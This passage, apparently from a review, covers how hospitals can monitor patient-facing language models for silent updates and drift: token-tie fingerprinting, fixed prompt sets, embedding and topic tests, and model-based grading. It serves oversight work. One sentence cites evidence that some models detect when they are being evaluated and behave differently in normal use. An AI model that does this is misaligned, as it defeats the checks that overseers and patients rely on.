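The researchers then checked 189 live services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, about one per service every 14 months. When they asked some suppliers about earlier suspected changes, two said they couldn't share details and two didn't reply. In a separate survey, only 23% of the services that responded returned log probabilities.

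Chauvin and colleagues (2026) detect changes to a model using only the text of its replies. They set the temperature to zero, which removes deliberate randomness, so most prompts produce the same first token every time. For a few prompts, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and tiny rounding differences determine which one appears. Even a slight change to the model usually breaks the tie, after which only one of the two tokens appears.

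To find such prompts, they send very short ones three times each and keep those that produce more than one answer. They collect 50 reference answers per prompt, then check the model by sending five of the prompts three times each. If the ties are exact, an unchanged model has a 25% chance of giving the same answer all three times on one prompt, and about a 0.1% chance of doing so on all five. In tests on altered models, the method reached an AUROC of 0.90 and cost about $2.20 a year. The next-best method that uses only text reached 0.61.

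A live trial on 53 services found eight lasting changes in 23 days. A supplier's public changelog confirmed one of them, the replacement of a model with an entirely different one. A change counted only if the results had been stable for at least four days before it and stayed different for at least four days after it, so the trial could not find changes near its beginning or end. That is 2.4 changes per service per year, compared with 0.86 in the earlier study. The services and thresholds differed, so this doesn't show that changes have become more frequent.

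Neither live study had a complete record of real changes to compare with its alarms, so the methods' detection and false alarm rates in live use are unknown. Both methods can also raise an alarm after a single step of retraining, a change patients might never notice. A hospital that receives such an alarm still has to find out whether the replies have become worse.

### Rerunning fixed test prompts

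Staff can check whether a language model has changed by rerunning a fixed set of prompts with agreed answers on a schedule, much as they can rerun archived cases through other AI systems. *A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel for Patient-Facing Black-Box Large Language Models in Healthcare* proposes such a set and compares it to the control materials that laboratories run. Its prompts are multiple-choice, so the results are easy to count, but they may reveal little about how a full reply would explain a risk to a worried patient.

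Using the same prompts each time also makes the comparison more sensitive. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 prompts correctly one month and 82 the next. A test that treated these as two independent samples would give a p-value of about 0.10. But if nine prompts went from right to wrong and only one went from wrong to right, chance would produce a split at least this uneven only about 2% of the time.

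Random variation in a chatbot's answers can be mistaken for a model update. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* compares chatbots' answers to 12 clinical scenarios in April 2024 and March 2025. Gemini changed seven answers, Copilot five and ChatGPT four, and the changes brought some answers closer to clinical guidelines and others further away. If an unchanged chatbot had a 20% chance of answering each scenario differently on a second run, four or more answers would change about 21% of the time, but seven or more only 0.4% of the time. A hospital should therefore run each prompt several times at the start to measure the normal variation.

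Larger clinical tests show more clearly that performance can change. *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews* reports that GPT-4's agreement, sensitivity and specificity on the same task differed significantly between September 2023, January 2024 and April 2025. Overall agreement also varied with the wording of the prompt, from 86.0% to 87.6% across three versions. The hospital's own software team could therefore change performance by editing the prompt template. Three test dates in 19 months can't show how quickly a weekly check would have raised an alarm, or how many false alarms it would have produced.

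A hospital may not be able to tell from a product's name which version it is using. Zhang (2026), in *Same Name, Moving Target*, points out that "GPT-4" referred to several versions whose behaviour differed materially. Accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% in the March 2023 version to 51% in the June 2023 version. If the supplier provides the exact version, hospitals should record it with each test result.

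A fixed set of prompts can't reveal a change in what patients ask. If it contains no questions about a new drug, its results will stay the same even if half of all patients start asking about that drug. Rao and colleagues also cite evidence that some models can detect when someone is evaluating them, so these models may behave differently in normal use.

### Text embeddings and topics

To monitor what patients ask, a hospital can convert each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that is usually similar for texts with similar meanings. It can then compare live embeddings with those from the reference period, using maximum mean discrepancy or a classifier test, as it would for image features. Messages from the same conversation are not independent, so each conversation should count once.

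An embedding can miss a small difference in wording that matters clinically. "My chest pain has gone" and "My chest pain has come back" share most of their words and may have similar embeddings. The test can also react to harmless changes, such as longer messages after the hospital redesigns its website. If the supplier updates the embedding software, all the embeddings may change even though patients write as before. The hospital should keep using the same version, or convert the reference messages again after an update.

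Topics are easier to interpret. Software sorts messages into groups such as appointments, side effects and test results, and a chi-squared test compares the number in each group with the number from the reference period. Sorting errors make the comparison less accurate, and software with a fixed list of topics may put questions about a new disease into an existing group. Broad topics can hide important changes, while narrow ones contain few messages and may expose details about individual patients. Clio, Anthropic's tool for analysing how people use Claude, faces the same trade-off between privacy and detail. Rao and colleagues cite its developers on this trade-off and on the difficulty of knowing what a user intended.

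A hospital can analyse the model's replies in a similar way. *You've Changed* (2025) applies Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests to the linguistic features of generated text to detect whether the model behind an API has changed. The tests could distinguish one language model from another, which is probably easier than detecting a small update to one model. If a hospital applied them to ordinary replies, a change in patients' questions could also trigger an alarm. The hospital can avoid this by comparing replies to the same prompts.

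### Grading by another model

When there is no single correct reply, a second language model can grade each reply against written criteria. This is cheaper than asking clinicians, but the grader also makes mistakes, and its supplier may update it.

Suppose 5% of replies are bad, and the grader fails 80% of the bad replies and 5% of the good ones. The table shows how an update to the grader could look like a decline in the system it checks.

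| Situation | Replies that are really bad | Replies that the grader fails |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | 8.8% |
| Grader's supplier updates it, and it now fails 8% of good replies | 5% | 11.6% |
| No update to the grader, but twice as many bad replies | 10% | 12.5% |

The hospital can detect the update by having the grader assess the same few hundred clinician-graded replies each month. If its grades for these replies change, the grader has changed. *Human-anchored longitudinal comparison of generative AI with a bias-calibrated LLM-as-judge* also calibrates a model's grades against human ones, and fixes its analysis plan in advance. The hospital also needs clinicians to grade a random sample of new replies, because the grader may be less accurate on new kinds of question. Prediction-powered risk monitoring can then use the clinicians' grades to correct the estimated error rate.

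Language models can also produce labels for other medical AI systems. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) examines whether labels for a triage tool are more reliable when several models read the radiology reports and vote on the findings than when a single model reads them. If three models were each right 90% of the time and made independent mistakes, a majority vote would be right 97% of the time, but shared mistakes would reduce this gain. Voting also can't correct a radiologist's error in the report.

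Hospitals often use language models for several tasks, and each task produces too few known errors to reveal a decline. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) proposes monitoring shared capabilities, such as summarising, across all the tools that depend on them. Suppose clinicians check 500 outputs a month from each of three summarising tools, and bad outputs rise from 1% to 2%. Each tool goes from five bad outputs to ten, which could easily be chance. Together they go from 15 to 30, which would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. As with pooling data from several clinics, this helps only if the tools share the cause of the decline, for example because they use the same supplier's model.
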